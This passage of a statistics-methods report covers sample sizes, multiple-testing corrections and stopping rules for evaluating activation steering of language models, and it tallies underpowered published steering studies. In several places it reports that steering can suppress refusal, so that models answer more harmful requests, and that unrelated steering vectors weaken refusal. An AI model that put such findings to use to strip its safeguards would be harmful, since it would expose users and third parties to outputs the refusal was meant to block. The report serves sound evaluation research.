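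| 5 points | 120 | 250 | 620 |

These are best-case figures. If the intervention really lowers the score by 1 point, only 1 point of a 2-point margin remains, so at 10% disagreement the test needs 6,200 items instead of 1,550. An equivalence test with a 2-point margin needs about 2,140. Drug trials usually use a stricter one-sided false-positive rate of 2.5%, which would raise the 1,550 items to about 1,960.

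Requiring several benchmarks to pass also lowers power. Even if the intervention is harmless, four independent tests with 80% power each will all pass only 41% of the time.

Raj's limit on accuracy loss was a non-inferiority test of this kind. With 1,500 questions and disagreement on 5% of them, a harmless setting would meet the 1-point allowance on a single capability set only about 41% of the time.

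### How to justify a margin

The margin should come from what users of the model can tolerate. One way to set it is to weigh the loss against the benefit. If an intervention gains $G$ points on a share $\pi$ of tasks and risks a loss on the rest, it breaks even when the loss on the rest is

$$M = \frac{\pi\, G}{1 - \pi}$$

The tool-checking program raises scores on corrupted tasks by about 17 points. If 10% of real tasks involve a corrupted result, the program helps overall only if it lowers scores on the other tasks by less than 1.9 points. Panthi and Abdelfattah instead calculate how common corrupted results would have to be for the program to be worth using. Taking the unfavorable end of both their intervals, they get about 32% of tasks.

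The significance of a drop also depends on the starting score. A fall from 95% to 93% raises the error rate by 40%, while a fall from 60% to 58% raises it by 5%. If the model was already guessing on a test, its score could barely fall, so an unchanged score is no evidence that the capability was preserved.

*FaithSteer-BENCH* illustrates several of these problems. It fixes the strength of each steering method in advance, then applies three pass-or-fail gates for control, capability and robustness to changed prompts. The capability gate allows an average loss of 2 points across RACE (reading comprehension), MMLU, OpenBookQA (elementary science) and GLUE. The benchmark bases all its thresholds on how methods scored on separate development data. This avoids fitting the thresholds to the test results, but they reflect what current methods achieve rather than how much loss a user could accept.

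The capability gate also compares the measured loss with the 2-point margin without using a confidence interval. A method with a true loss of exactly 2 points would pass half the time, however many questions the test had. With 400 questions and 10% disagreement, a method with a true loss of 3 points would pass about a quarter of the time.

The table gives the average change in score for Llama 2 7B across the eight behaviors that the benchmark steers.

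| Method | RACE | MMLU | OpenBookQA | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive activation addition | −0.3 | +0.1 | +1.0 | −0.4 |
| Inference-time intervention | −9.6 | −5.3 | −5.4 | +0.4 |
| Principal component | −20.4 | −14.4 | −16.3 | +3.6 |

The large losses on the first three tests are clearly real. GLUE shows no such losses, probably because the unsteered model scored only about 32% on it, which is worse than guessing on questions that mostly have two answers. Including GLUE in the average makes harmful methods look less harmful.

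When the target was refusal, contrastive activation addition passed the capability gate on all four models, and inference-time intervention failed on all four. The failures are mostly clear, but the pass on Qwen 2.5 7B is not. Its four reported changes average −1.75 points, and showing that a measured loss of that size lies within a 2-point margin would take about 43,000 questions at 10% disagreement. The unsteered scores also vary between the eight sets of results, even though the model is the same. The largest difference, 3 points for Llama 2 13B on OpenBookQA, exceeds the margin.

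None of these eight combinations passed the control gate, and only one passed the robustness gate. The control scores are even less precise than the capability scores. Most move in steps of 0.02, which suggests about 50 items per behavior. For Llama 2 7B, the corrigibility and hallucination results are identical for every method, probably because of a copying error.

### Rare harms and the rule of three

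Some failures are serious enough that even a 1% rate is too high. For these, researchers often report that a test found none. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent items is $(1-p)^n$. The upper 95% bound is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With no failures in 100 items, the upper bound on the true failure rate is still about 3%. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 300 items with no failures, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000. A single failure raises the bound to about $4.7/n$, so a test can fail to show that the rate is below 1% even when it is. If the true rate is 0.1%, a 300-item test has about a 26% chance of at least one failure, which would push the bound above 1%.

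Reblitz-Richardson's 43% upper limit on compliance after seven refusals comes from this rule. The rule is a loose approximation for so few items, and the exact limit is 35%.

To show that an intervention preserved a capability, the test needs items that the model could already do without it. In one of Panthi and Abdelfattah's experiments, an agent handled 50 simulated retail tasks with a corrupted order status. The notes turned 14 failures into successes and no successes into failures. But the agent had completed only six of the tasks without the notes, so only those six could get worse. With no failures in six, the exact 95% upper bound on harm is 39% of the tasks that the agent could already do. Dividing 3 by 50 would give a bound of 6%, but that calculation includes 44 tasks that the agent already failed without the notes.

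The rule also assumes independent items, so 300 answers to 30 prompts provide less evidence than answers to 300 different prompts. If the unmodified model sometimes fails as well, the researcher needs a paired comparison of the two models' failure rates.

### SteeringSafety, a broad test of side effects

An intervention can also change behaviors that nobody meant to alter. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) is a benchmark that measures such changes with 18 datasets grouped into nine "perspectives": refusal, two kinds of bias, two kinds of hallucination, social behaviors such as sycophancy, reasoning, honesty, and moral and political judgment.

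The study applied five steering methods to Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The methods differ in how they find a direction in the activations and in whether they add or remove it. Each intervention aimed to suppress refusal or to reduce one kind of hallucination or bias, and the study then measured everything else in the benchmark.

No method worked best in every case. Suppressing refusal was easiest. On Llama and Qwen, the two methods that remove a direction closed more than half of the gap between the unsteered score and full compliance with harmful requests. Bias reduction closed less than 20% of the corresponding gap. Side effects were largest on social behaviors, which degraded by up to 76%. Suppressing refusal also lowered scores on everyday moral judgments by up to 26%, and hallucination steering moved political answers to the left in one model and to the right in another.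 Applying the steering vector only to prompts that resembled the target usually reduced the side effects.

Reasoning scores barely changed, with average shifts below 2 points. The two main reasoning tests have 448 and 500 questions. If steering changed whether the model was right on 5% of the questions in the larger test, a measured change of exactly zero would rule out a loss of more than about 1.6 points. The tests therefore give fairly good evidence that reasoning was preserved, but they cover only single-token answers, and steering might do more damage to a long chain of reasoning.

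A further test, on long documents, provides much weaker evidence that capabilities were preserved. It has 180 questions, and Llama scored 26.1% without steering, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. Siu and colleagues suggest that the steering directions may not apply well to long texts. A simpler explanation is that the model could barely do this test before steering, so its score had little room to fall.

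### How much of a side-effect score is noise

Siu and colleagues combine the side effects into an entanglement score, the root mean square of the changes:

$$E = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \Delta_k^2}$$

Here $\Delta_k$ is the change in score on dataset $k$, and $K$ is the number of datasets outside the target. Squaring prevents both real changes and random errors from cancelling across datasets. If steering has no true average effect on a dataset of $n$ items, the expected value of $\Delta_k^2$ is $d/n$, not zero. With 100 items and 10% disagreement, sampling error alone gives a score of about 3 points.

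The models answered at temperature 0, so this noise comes only from the choice of questions. The table compares some of the published scores with the scores noise alone would produce at two assumed disagreement rates. The harmful share is the part of the squared total that comes from changes for the worse.

| Target steered → area measured | Items per dataset | Score | Harmful share | Noise at 5% | Noise at 10% |
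|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal → social behaviors | 109–110 | 12.9 | 99% | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| Hallucination → social behaviors | 109–110 | 4.2 | 62% | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| Bias → social behaviors | 109–110 | 3.7 | 67% | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| Bias → hallucination | 100–1,000 | 2.2 | 52% | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Refusal → moral judgment | 750 | 9.7 | 92% | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Refusal → reasoning | 448–500 | 0.9 | 93% | 1.0 | 1.5 |

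The effects of suppressing refusal are far too large to be noise. The effect of bias steering on hallucination is about what noise would produce at 10% disagreement, and its almost even split between harm and benefit also fits noise. Social behaviors have the smallest datasets, so their scores are the noisiest, which exaggerates their lead over other areas. The reasoning score is so low that steering must have changed fewer than 5% of answers, though the high share of harmful effects may still reflect a small real loss.

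A correction subtracts the expected noise from each squared change:

$$E_{\text{corrected}}^2 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\Delta_k^2 - \mathrm{SE}_k^2\right)$$

$\mathrm{SE}_k$ is the standard error of the paired change on dataset $k$. If the sum is negative, the data show no side effects beyond noise, and the researcher can report zero. At a 10% disagreement rate, the correction lowers the effect of hallucination steering on social behaviors from 4.2 to 2.9 points, but it lowers the effect of refusal steering only from 12.9 to 12.5. A proper correction would use each dataset's own disagreement rate.

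Another option, which needs no standard errors, is to split each dataset into random halves, measure the change in each half, multiply the two changes, and average the products across datasets. Errors in the two halves are independent, so they cancel on average.

Siu and colleagues' formula for the entanglement score has no term for sampling error. They do split the squared total into harmful and beneficial parts, and find that 84.3% of it is harmful, which is strong evidence that most of the total is not sampling error. They also run paired t-tests on the individual changes, corrected for multiple comparisons, but the score includes every change, whether or not it is significant.

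Noise also affects the comparison of methods, which divides the gain on the target by the entanglement score. At 10% disagreement, a bias-steering method with no side effects would still have an entanglement score of about 2 points, averaged over all the datasets outside the target. The ratio is therefore too low for the methods with the smallest side effects.

### Side effects across 67 behaviors

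*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured how steering each of about 50 behaviors affects the rest of a list of 67. The study used two Gemma 3 models and Qwen 2.5 7B. Its 96 prompts covered six settings, such as coding, emotional support and borderline-harmful requests, so that each behavior had a chance to appear. The models generated 20 responses to each prompt, four at each of five steering strengths, and another language model rated every response from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviors.

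The study fitted a line to each prompt's ratings as steering strength increased and averaged the 96 slopes. Its significance test correctly treats the 96 prompts, not the 1,920 responses, as the sample. The smallest effect the design can detect is 0.10 to 0.12 points across the full range of steering strengths. As a control, steering along random directions moved the ratings by only about 0.007 points. Two separate sets of prompts gave similar patterns of side effects, with rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.86.

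Steering one behavior had a significant side effect on another in 33% to 50% of pairs, with a median size of 0.20 to 0.25 points. Many of these side effects came from one broad pattern, in which steering made responses either longer and more explanatory or shorter. In 18% to 26% of the pairs where each behavior significantly affected the other, the two effects had opposite signs. For example, steering one Gemma model toward thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Using only unsteered text, Ong and colleagues correctly predicted the direction of 68% to 78% of the larger side effects they flagged.

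Their table of effects sets every non-significant entry to zero. For a typical steered behavior, this removes at least half of the possible side effects, including real ones smaller than about 0.1 points. It also makes counts of side effects hard to compare. On the smaller Gemma model, steering initiative affected 36 other behaviors and steering the detection of harmful intent affected nine, but some of that gap could come from differences in measurement precision. An equivalence test with a margin of, say, 0.15 points would separate the pairs of behaviors where the data show that steering changes little from those where the data are too noisy to tell.

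## Planning the trial: tuning, multiple tests and early stopping

A trial with enough items can still give a false result if the researcher picks the best of many settings, tests many behaviors, or stops when the result looks good. Each of these makes an apparent effect more likely to arise by chance.

### Why the best setting looks better than it is

A researcher who uses a steering vector has to choose a layer and a strength, and most studies try many combinations. Every measured effect contains some noise, and the setting with the highest score is usually one whose score noise has raised. The table shows how large this bias can be when no setting has any true effect. Each setting runs on 100 prompts with 25% disagreement, so the standard error is 5 points.

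| Settings tried | Average gain of the best, independent errors | Average gain of the best, errors correlated at 0.5 | Chance that the best is significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.5% |
| 5 | 5.8 | 4.1 | 12% |
| 20 | 9.3 | 6.6 | 40% |
| 100 | 12.5 | 8.9 | 92% |

The last column assumes independent errors and counts only gains in the intended direction. Errors are usually correlated, because all settings share the same prompts and unsteered answers.

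Tuning is still worthwhile when the settings' true effects differ. Suppose the true effects of 20 settings average 5 points with a standard deviation of 5, and the errors are independent. The best-scoring setting will show a gain of about 18 points, while its true effect is about 12. That is more than twice the average setting's effect, but the gain measured during tuning is about 50% too high.

The remedy is to tune on one set of items, fix the setting, and measure the effect on fresh items. The tuning set can be fairly small. In this example, 50 tuning prompts yield a setting whose true effect averages about 10 points, 100 prompts about 12, and 400 prompts about 13. Tuning includes every choice the researcher makes after seeing scores, such as the type of training prompt, the wording of the grader's instructions and the behaviors to report.

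Paruchuri, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Language*, report results with and without this bias. They studied models that read both images and text. Their intervention runs a model a second time with some detail removed from its text activations, then pushes the answer away from the one this second run favors. A strength setting controls how much detail to remove. They measured accuracy on six visual tasks in three ways:

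| How the strength was chosen | Qwen2.5-VL-7B (points) | Average of seven models (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Best for each task, on the test questions | +5.4 | +3.9 |
| Best on the other five tasks | +3.3 | +0.9 |
| Same fixed strength everywhere | +3.3 | 0.0 |

Most of the average gain disappears when the strength is chosen without using the test questions. Some of that drop may be a real loss of performance, because tasks may need different strengths and the second method cannot adjust the strength for each task. Tuning on separate questions from the same task would settle this.

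Paruchuri and colleagues call the significance tests on the best settings nominal, meaning that the p-values are not corrected for the search over settings. They also tested the effect on Qwen2.5-VL-7B at the fixed strength. Across all 771 questions, the intervention corrected 75 wrong answers but made 50 right ones wrong, a net gain of 3.2 points (p = 0.025). The minimum detectable effect for this comparison is 4.1 points, so a significant estimate of 3.2 is probably somewhat exaggerated. None of the six tasks showed a significant effect on its own after correction for multiple tests.

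### How corrections for multiple tests affect sample size

A researcher who tests 40 behaviors separately at the 5% level has an 87% chance of at least one false positive if the intervention does nothing and the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the false-positive rate by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%. Each test then needs more items:

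| Number of tests | False-positive rate per test | Items needed, relative to one test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1% | 1.49 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 1.70 |
| 20 | 0.25% | 1.90 |
| 40 | 0.125% | 2.11 |
| 100 | 0.05% | 2.38 |

With 25% disagreement, detecting a 5-point effect with 80% power takes about 780 items when testing one behavior, and about 1,640 items per behavior when testing 40 and correcting for multiple tests. If the researcher applies the correction but keeps 780 items per behavior, power falls to 34%.

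Two other corrections lose less power. Both start by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest. Holm's method compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. It gives the same protection as Bonferroni and never finds fewer effects. Kotawala notes that the factor of 2.11 is therefore an upper bound for Holm. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the significant results. It finds the last p-value in the list that is at or below 0.05 × rank ÷ number of tests, and counts that result and all those before it as significant.

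The methods can give different answers for the same five p-values:

| Behavior | p-value | Bonferroni cutoff | Holm cutoff | Benjamini–Hochberg cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Refusal | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| Hallucination | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| Corrigibility | 0.045 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| Myopia | 0.300 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

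Four results are significant without a correction, three with Benjamini–Hochberg, two with Holm and one with Bonferroni. Holm suits a paper that will make a separate claim about each behavior. Benjamini–Hochberg, which controls the false discovery rate, suits a screen of many behaviors, where a follow-up study will catch the false positives.

The simplest option is to name one primary outcome before the trial, such as the average effect across all behaviors, and report the individual behaviors as secondary results. A single primary test needs no correction for multiple testing. Neither does a claim that requires several tests to pass, such as "the behavior changed and capability did not fall". If that claim is false, at least one of the tests ought to fail, and the chance that it passes by mistake is at most 5%. But each test then needs more than 80% power for the whole claim to have 80%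 power, as it does when several capability benchmarks must all pass.

### When an interval excludes zero but the corrected test fails

In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) steered a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model while it wrote stories, trying to change the share of "social" events, which alter relationships between characters. At each of six steering strengths, they compared 100 stories steered toward social events, 100 steered away from them, 100 steered with a random direction of the same size, and 100 unsteered.

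| Strength | Steered toward (points) | Steered away (points) | Random direction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +5.9 | −5.6 | – |
| 16 | +17.1 | −24.4 | −6.6 |
| 32 | +26.1 | −32.7 | −7.8 |

At strength 4, the 95% intervals are 0.8 to 11.0 and −10.5 to −0.7, so both exclude zero. But after Holm's correction for testing two directions, both p-values are 0.0549, so neither result is significant. The intervals don't include this correction. The p-values match because Holm's method doubles the smaller original value, about 0.027, and raises the other to match if it is below the doubled value. Steering at this strength may well work, and a p-value of 0.0549 is barely weaker evidence than one of 0.05.

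The correction covers only the two directions at each strength, not all 12 tests. At strengths 16 and 32, every adjusted p-value is below 0.001, so those results would remain significant if the correction covered all 12.

Comparing the steered model only with the unsteered model is not enough. Steering along the random direction reduced the share of social events by 7 to 8 points at the higher strengths, so part of the effect of steering away probably comes simply from disturbing the model. Relative to the random direction rather than the unsteered model, steering away at strength 16 lowered the share by 17.8 points instead of 24.4, and steering toward raised it by 23.7 instead of 17.1. Jung and colleagues used only one random direction and acknowledge that others might behave differently. A better control uses a new random direction for each behavior or each fit.

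The main experiment also reused the 30 random seeds from the pilot that led the researchers to choose OLMo over another model. New seeds would have made the main experiment an independent check on the pilot. At strength 4, the gain fell from 12.3 points in the pilot to 5.9 in the larger sample, but at strength 16 it rose from 12.8 to 17.1.

Another analysis by Jung and colleagues could not have produced a significant result. It applied Holm's correction to 1,300 tests, so the smallest p-value had to be below 0.000038. Each p-value came from 10,000 bootstrap samples, so it could not be lower than about 0.0001. They point this out and treat the analysis as descriptive. A resampling test needs at least as many resamples as the number of tests divided by 0.05, which is 26,000 for 1,300 tests and 800 for 40.

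### Why checking early raises false positives

Researchers often look at the results while a test is running and stop once the effect is significant. If there is no true effect, the running estimate still drifts up and down by chance, and each extra look makes it more likely that at least one will find the estimate beyond the cutoff. With equally spaced looks at the usual cutoff of 1.96 standard errors, the false-positive rate is 8% for two looks, 14% for five, 19% for ten and 25% for twenty. It approaches 100% as the number of looks grows without limit.

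*Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), a study of how language models read price charts, notes that researchers who pay for each query routinely cut evaluations short because of budget limits or interim results. Stopping for lack of money does no harm if the results did not influence the decision.

A group-sequential test allows a few planned looks at the data and uses stricter cutoffs to keep the overall false-positive rate at 5%. Clinical trials have used two such designs for decades. The Pocock design uses the same cutoff at every look, while the O'Brien–Fleming design starts with a very strict cutoff and ends with one close to that of an ordinary single test. The table compares them for a 5-point effect, 25% disagreement and 80% power.

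| Design | Cutoffs (standard errors) | Most items | Average items if the effect is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One analysis | 1.96 | 780 | 780 |
| O'Brien–Fleming, five looks | 4.56, 3.23, 2.63, 2.28, 2.04 | 800 | 640 |
| Pocock, five looks | 2.41 each time | 955 | 620 |

O'Brien–Fleming is usually the better choice, because it shortens the test nearly as much on average as the other design and adds only about 3% to the maximum length. Neither design shortens the test much if the intervention has no effect, unless the researcher also plans a rule for stopping when the test is unlikely to find one. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026), which applies sequential tests to model evaluation, reports that stopping early often saves more computation than the repeated checks use.

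Stopping early also exaggerates the effect. A Pocock test stops at the first look, after 191 items, only if the measured effect is at least 8.7 points, even if the true effect is 5. A trial meant to estimate the effect accurately should therefore run to its full size.

### Tests that allow a look after every item

Anytime-valid tests let the researcher check the results after every item and stop at any point. Most rely on e-values, which *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains as the winnings of a bettor who wagers against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, the game is fair, so a bettor who starts with $1 has at most a 5% chance of reaching $20, however long the game lasts. The test rejects the null hypothesis when the bettor reaches $20.

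For a paired yes/no test, the bettor can bet on the direction of each changed answer. Suppose the bettor expects 60% of changes to go up. Each upward change multiplies the money by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and each downward change multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. After 15 upward and 10 downward changes, as in the 100-prompt example, the bettor has

$$1.2^{15} \times 0.8^{10} \approx \$1.65$$

which is very weak evidence of an effect. If 60% of changes really do go up and a quarter of answers change, the bettor reaches $20 after about 610 items on average, but one run in five needs more than about 880. A one-sided test of fixed size with 80% power uses about 610 every time. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) shows that this kind of bet is equivalent to a classic sequential test by the statistician Abraham Wald, without Wald's rule for accepting the null hypothesis.

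The bet works poorly if the guess is wrong. If only 55% of changes go up, the bettor's money typically stops growing. Spreading the money over many possible effect sizes avoids this problem but makes the test slower. Using a spread-out bet on MMLU-Pro, Kotawala found that a comparison needed 2.15 times as many items as it would with an ordinary test. Five of the nine gaps between neighboring models were unresolved, up from four.

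Anytime-valid tests still need independent bets, so when items come in groups, *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* bets once on each group's average score. A steering trial could likewise bet once on each behavior's average. For tuning, *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) runs a separate betting test for each setting and multiplies the winnings from successive rounds, which remains valid even though earlier results decide which settings to keep testing. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* reports that Bayes factors are unaffected by early stopping only under specific conditions, so Bayesian tests are not automatically a safe alternative.

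A researcher who can plan a few interim analyses in advance should use a group-sequential test. Anytime-valid tests need more data for the same power, but they are worth using when nobody knows how long data collection will last, as on a leaderboard that keeps adding models.

### Stopping when an estimate is precise enough

Optstop, a method from Pilditch of the UK AI Security Institute, instead ends a test when the 97% interval for a model's score is less than 5 points wide, or when more data have almost stopped narrowing it. It skipped an average of 81% of planned trials overall, 73% for yes/no scores and 95% for continuous scores, which carry more information per answer. Scores from the shortened tests differed from the full scores by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 at most.

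This rule has no false-positive rate because it does not test a hypothesis. It depends on the width of the interval, not on which version of a model is ahead, so it should cause much less bias than stopping at significance. It can still stop too soon when successes are very rare. In simulated data with a success rate of 0.65%, the basic rule stopped the test after 120 trials, when the estimate was 2.7%. Pilditch therefore added a safeguard that treats the interval as five times wider when the estimated rate is very low. With the safeguard, the test ran for 910 trials and the estimate was 0.8%.

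The intervals are also too narrow for conclusions about new items. In a simulation, intervals meant to contain the true average 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. Nearly all of the shortfall arises because Pilditch's interval is for the average over the sampled items, so it leaves out the error from differences between items. In the simulation, those differences contributed as much error as randomness in the answers, and an interval that omits half of the variance would contain the true average about 82% of the time. The method is therefore best for measuring performance on a fixed set of questions, or for deciding how many times to repeat each one.

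### Estimating power by simulation

No simple formula covers a trial with grouped items, several required tests and an early look. A researcher can instead simulate the trial many times from pilot data:

1. Collect item-by-item results for the two versions of the model, and keep a record of each item's behavior and prompt wording.
2. Set the true effect to the smallest one worth detecting. With yes/no scores, keep the share of items that change and redraw the direction of each change. For a 5-point effect with 25% disagreement, each changed item goes up with a probability of 60%.
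3. Build a simulated trial of the planned size by drawing whole behaviors at random, then items within them.
4. Run the exact analysis planned for the real trial, including its corrections and stopping rules.
5. Repeat 2,000 times. The share of simulated trials that reach the planned conclusion is the power, with a margin of error of about 2 points.

Step 2 does not rely on the pilot's effect, which may be exaggerated. Running the simulation again with an effect of zero gives the false-positive rate, which should be close to 5%. A third run should use a higher disagreement rate and a wider spread between behaviors than in the pilot, because both pilot estimates are rough.

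### A complete plan for a steering trial

Suppose a researcher wants to show that a steering recipe works for a model's behaviors in general and does little harm to its capabilities. The researcher first lists the behaviors the claim covers, then draws 60 at random for the test and another 10 for tuning.

| Part of the plan | Decision |
|---|---|
| Claim | On this model, the recipe increases target behaviors on average, does so more than random directions, and costs less than 2 points of accuracy |
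| Primary outcome | Average change in the rate of the target behavior, steered minus unsteered, across 60 behaviors |
| Smallest effect worth detecting | 8 points |
| Fitting | One vector per behavior, from 200 pairs of training answers |
| Tuning | 20 combinations of layer and strength, tried on the 10 tuning behaviors with 50 prompts each and on 500 capability questions; one combination then fixed for all 60 test behaviors |
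| Behavior items | 40 new open-ended prompts per behavior, divided evenly among four system prompts |
| Repeats | One answer per prompt in each condition, plus a second unsteered run to measure ordinary randomness |
| Controls | A different random direction of equal size for each behavior, and a written instruction asking for the behavior |
| Capability items | 4,800 questions, with 80 assigned to each vector |
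| Early looks | None |

The researcher averages the differences within each behavior and runs a t-test on the 60 averages, then does the same for the comparison between steering and random directions. The capability test is a non-inferiority test with a 2-point margin on the 60 average changes in accuracy. The claim requires all three tests to pass, so none needs a correction for multiple testing. Garbled responses count as not showing the behavior, and the researcher reports how often they occur. A human also labels a sample of steered and unsteered responses to check the grader.

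The comparison with the written instruction is a secondary result, reported with a confidence interval. The effects on individual behaviors are also secondary results, with false-discovery control. With 40 prompts, an effect on a single behavior would have to be about 20 points to be detected reliably, even without a correction for multiple tests.

If effects have a standard deviation of 15 points across behaviors and steering changes 25% of graded answers, each of the two behavior tests has about 95% power. Suppose also that steering changes the score on 10% of capability questions and that the true capability loss has a standard deviation of 2 points across vectors. All three tests then pass at least 88% of the time if the average loss is zero, and at least 78% if it is half a point. The tuning data give a first estimate of most of these quantities, so the researcher should rerun the power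 simulation with those estimates before starting the test and add behaviors if power is too low.

| Stage | Calculation | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting 70 vectors | 70 × 200 pairs × 2 answers | 28,000 |
| Tuning, behavior | 10 × 50 prompts × 21 conditions | 10,500 |
| Tuning, capability | 500 questions × 21 conditions | 10,500 |
| Test, behavior | 2,400 prompts × 5 runs | 12,000 |
| Test, capability | 4,800 questions × 3 conditions | 14,400 |
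| Grading open-ended answers | 10,500 + 12,000 | 22,500 |
| Total | | 97,900 |

The 21 tuning conditions are the 20 settings and the unsteered model. The five behavior runs are two unsteered, one steered, one with random directions and one with the written instruction. The three capability conditions are one unsteered, one steered and one with the written instruction. The fitting calls take little compute because the model only reads existing answers. Trying 10 settings instead of 20 would save 15,000 calls.

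## How many published steering comparisons are underpowered

The tally below is an original calculation that uses the paired sample-size formula to check whether 17 tests from eleven steering papers, published in 2025 and 2026, had enough items. The set includes the main steering benchmarks and several smaller studies that report enough numbers to check. Because the papers were chosen rather than randomly sampled, the counts may not hold for the field as a whole.

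### How the tally works

Each test belongs to one of three classes, and each class has a target that does not depend on the paper's results. A test of an intervention against the unchanged model should detect a 10-point change in behavior. A test of one method against another should detect a 5-point difference, because two methods usually differ less from each other than from the unchanged model. A capability test should be able to rule out a loss of 2 points or more, the margin that *FaithSteer-BENCH* uses.

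The table gives the number of items each target needs for 80% power, with the assumed disagreement rate in parentheses. The first two rows leave out the small $\delta^2$ term.

| Class | Target | Items needed | With less disagreement | With more disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention against unchanged model | 10-point change | 200 (25%) | 80 (10%) | 315 (40%) |
| Method against method | 5-point difference | 785 (25%) | 315 (10%) | 1,260 (40%) |
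| Capability effect | Loss below 2 points | 1,550 (10%) | 770 (5%) | 3,900 (25%) |

The tally counts distinct prompts for each behavior or dataset, because most of these papers draw conclusions about individual behaviors. Repeated answers to one prompt do not count as extra items. If a paper's datasets differ in size, the tally uses the median size.

Graded scores, such as ratings from 0 to 100, have no disagreement rate, so a test that uses them is large enough if 2.80 standard errors are less than the target. One point means one hundredth of the scale's range. If a paper gives no numerical spread for its graded scores, the verdict is "cannot be determined". A verdict of "too few" means that the test had less than 80% power for the target, though the paper's conclusion may still be correct.

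### The test design that many papers inherited

Much of this work follows the 2023 paper by Panickssery and colleagues that introduced contrastive activation addition. They tested their vectors on questions with two possible answers, only one of which shows the target behavior. Their main measure was the average probability that the steered model gave to that answer. They also had another language model rate the steered model's open-ended responses.

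*FaithSteer-BENCH* keeps the two-answer format and reuses the refusal and hallucination datasets from that work. Its accuracies are consistent with test sets of 50 questions for seven behaviors and 43 for the eighth, survival instinct. With 50 questions and 25% disagreement, the minimum detectable effect is about 20 points. Yet one of the four requirements of the benchmark's control gate is an accuracy gain of at least 5 points, which on 50 questions means a net gain of at least three correct answers. A method with no true effect would meet that requirement about a quarter of the time, although it would also have to meet the other three.

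Test sets of this size are suitable for detecting large effects, which was a reasonable aim when nobody knew whether steering worked. They are much less suitable for ranking methods that all work to some degree.

### The steering table

One of the eleven papers, Li and Kasneci's *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (2026), has not appeared earlier in this report. It tests whether steering vectors for unrelated behaviors weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests, and whether correcting the vector prevents this. The study uses three models and three behaviors, chosen because earlier work had found them the easiest to steer. The harmful requests come from a public set of 100, so each of the seven test conditions has at most 100 independent items.

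| Paper | Behaviors or datasets | Items in each | Reported difference | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Intervention against unchanged model** | | | | |
| *FaithSteer-BENCH* | 8 behaviors | about 50 | 0 to +34 points (contrastive activation addition) | Too few |
| Li and Kasneci | 3 behaviors | at most 100 | 10.5 to 17.8 points more harmful requests answered | Too few |
| Siu and colleagues | 7 datasets | 100 to 1,000 | Largest for refusal, smallest for bias | Enough |
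| Braun and colleagues | 36 behaviors | 500 | About a third of items moved the wrong way | Enough |
| Jung and colleagues | 1 behavior | 100 stories per condition | +5.9 to +26.1 points | Enough |
| Ong and colleagues | about 50 steered, 67 measured | 96 | 7 to 8 points (median significant side effect) | Enough |
| **Method against method** | | | | |
| Wu and colleagues | 500 concepts per layer | 5 | Prompting ahead of sparse autoencoders by 26 to 47 points | Cannot be determined |
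| Jørgensen and Hansen | up to 50 concepts per forum | 20 | Sparse autoencoders close to a fine-tuning method | Cannot be determined |
| Bas and Novak | 50 behaviors | 1,000 | Steering ahead by 2.9 points to behind by 37.7 | Cannot be determined |
| Siu and colleagues | 7 datasets | 100 to 1,000 | Two of five methods well ahead on refusal | Enough |
| *FaithSteer-BENCH* | 8 behaviors | about 50 | Up to 60 points between two methods | Too few |
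| Li and Kasneci | 3 behaviors | at most 100 | 8.5 to 17.9 points between two corrections | Too few |
| **Capability effect** | | | | |
| Raj | 4 models | 1,172 to 1,500 | 37.5% of settings met a 1-point limit | Too few |
| Siu and colleagues | 3 reasoning tests | 180 to 500 | Average shift below 2 points | Too few |
| Li and Kasneci | 2 sets of harmless prompts | 100 and 250 | Little change in false refusals | Too few |
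| Sprejer and colleagues | 1 test | 171 | −18 points | Too few |
| *FaithSteer-BENCH* | 4 tests | not stated | −20 to +4 points (Llama 2 7B) | Cannot be determined |

Of the 17 tests, five were large enough, eight were too small and four could not be classified. Of the six tests that compared a method with an unchanged model, four were large enough and two were too small. Of the six that compared methods with each other, one was large enough, two were too small and three could not be classified. Of the five capability tests, four were too small and one could not be classified.

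The totals depend moderately on the assumed disagreement rates. At the lower rates in the first table, seven tests are large enough and six are too small. At the higher rates, four are large enough and nine are too small. The other four tests are undetermined in both cases.

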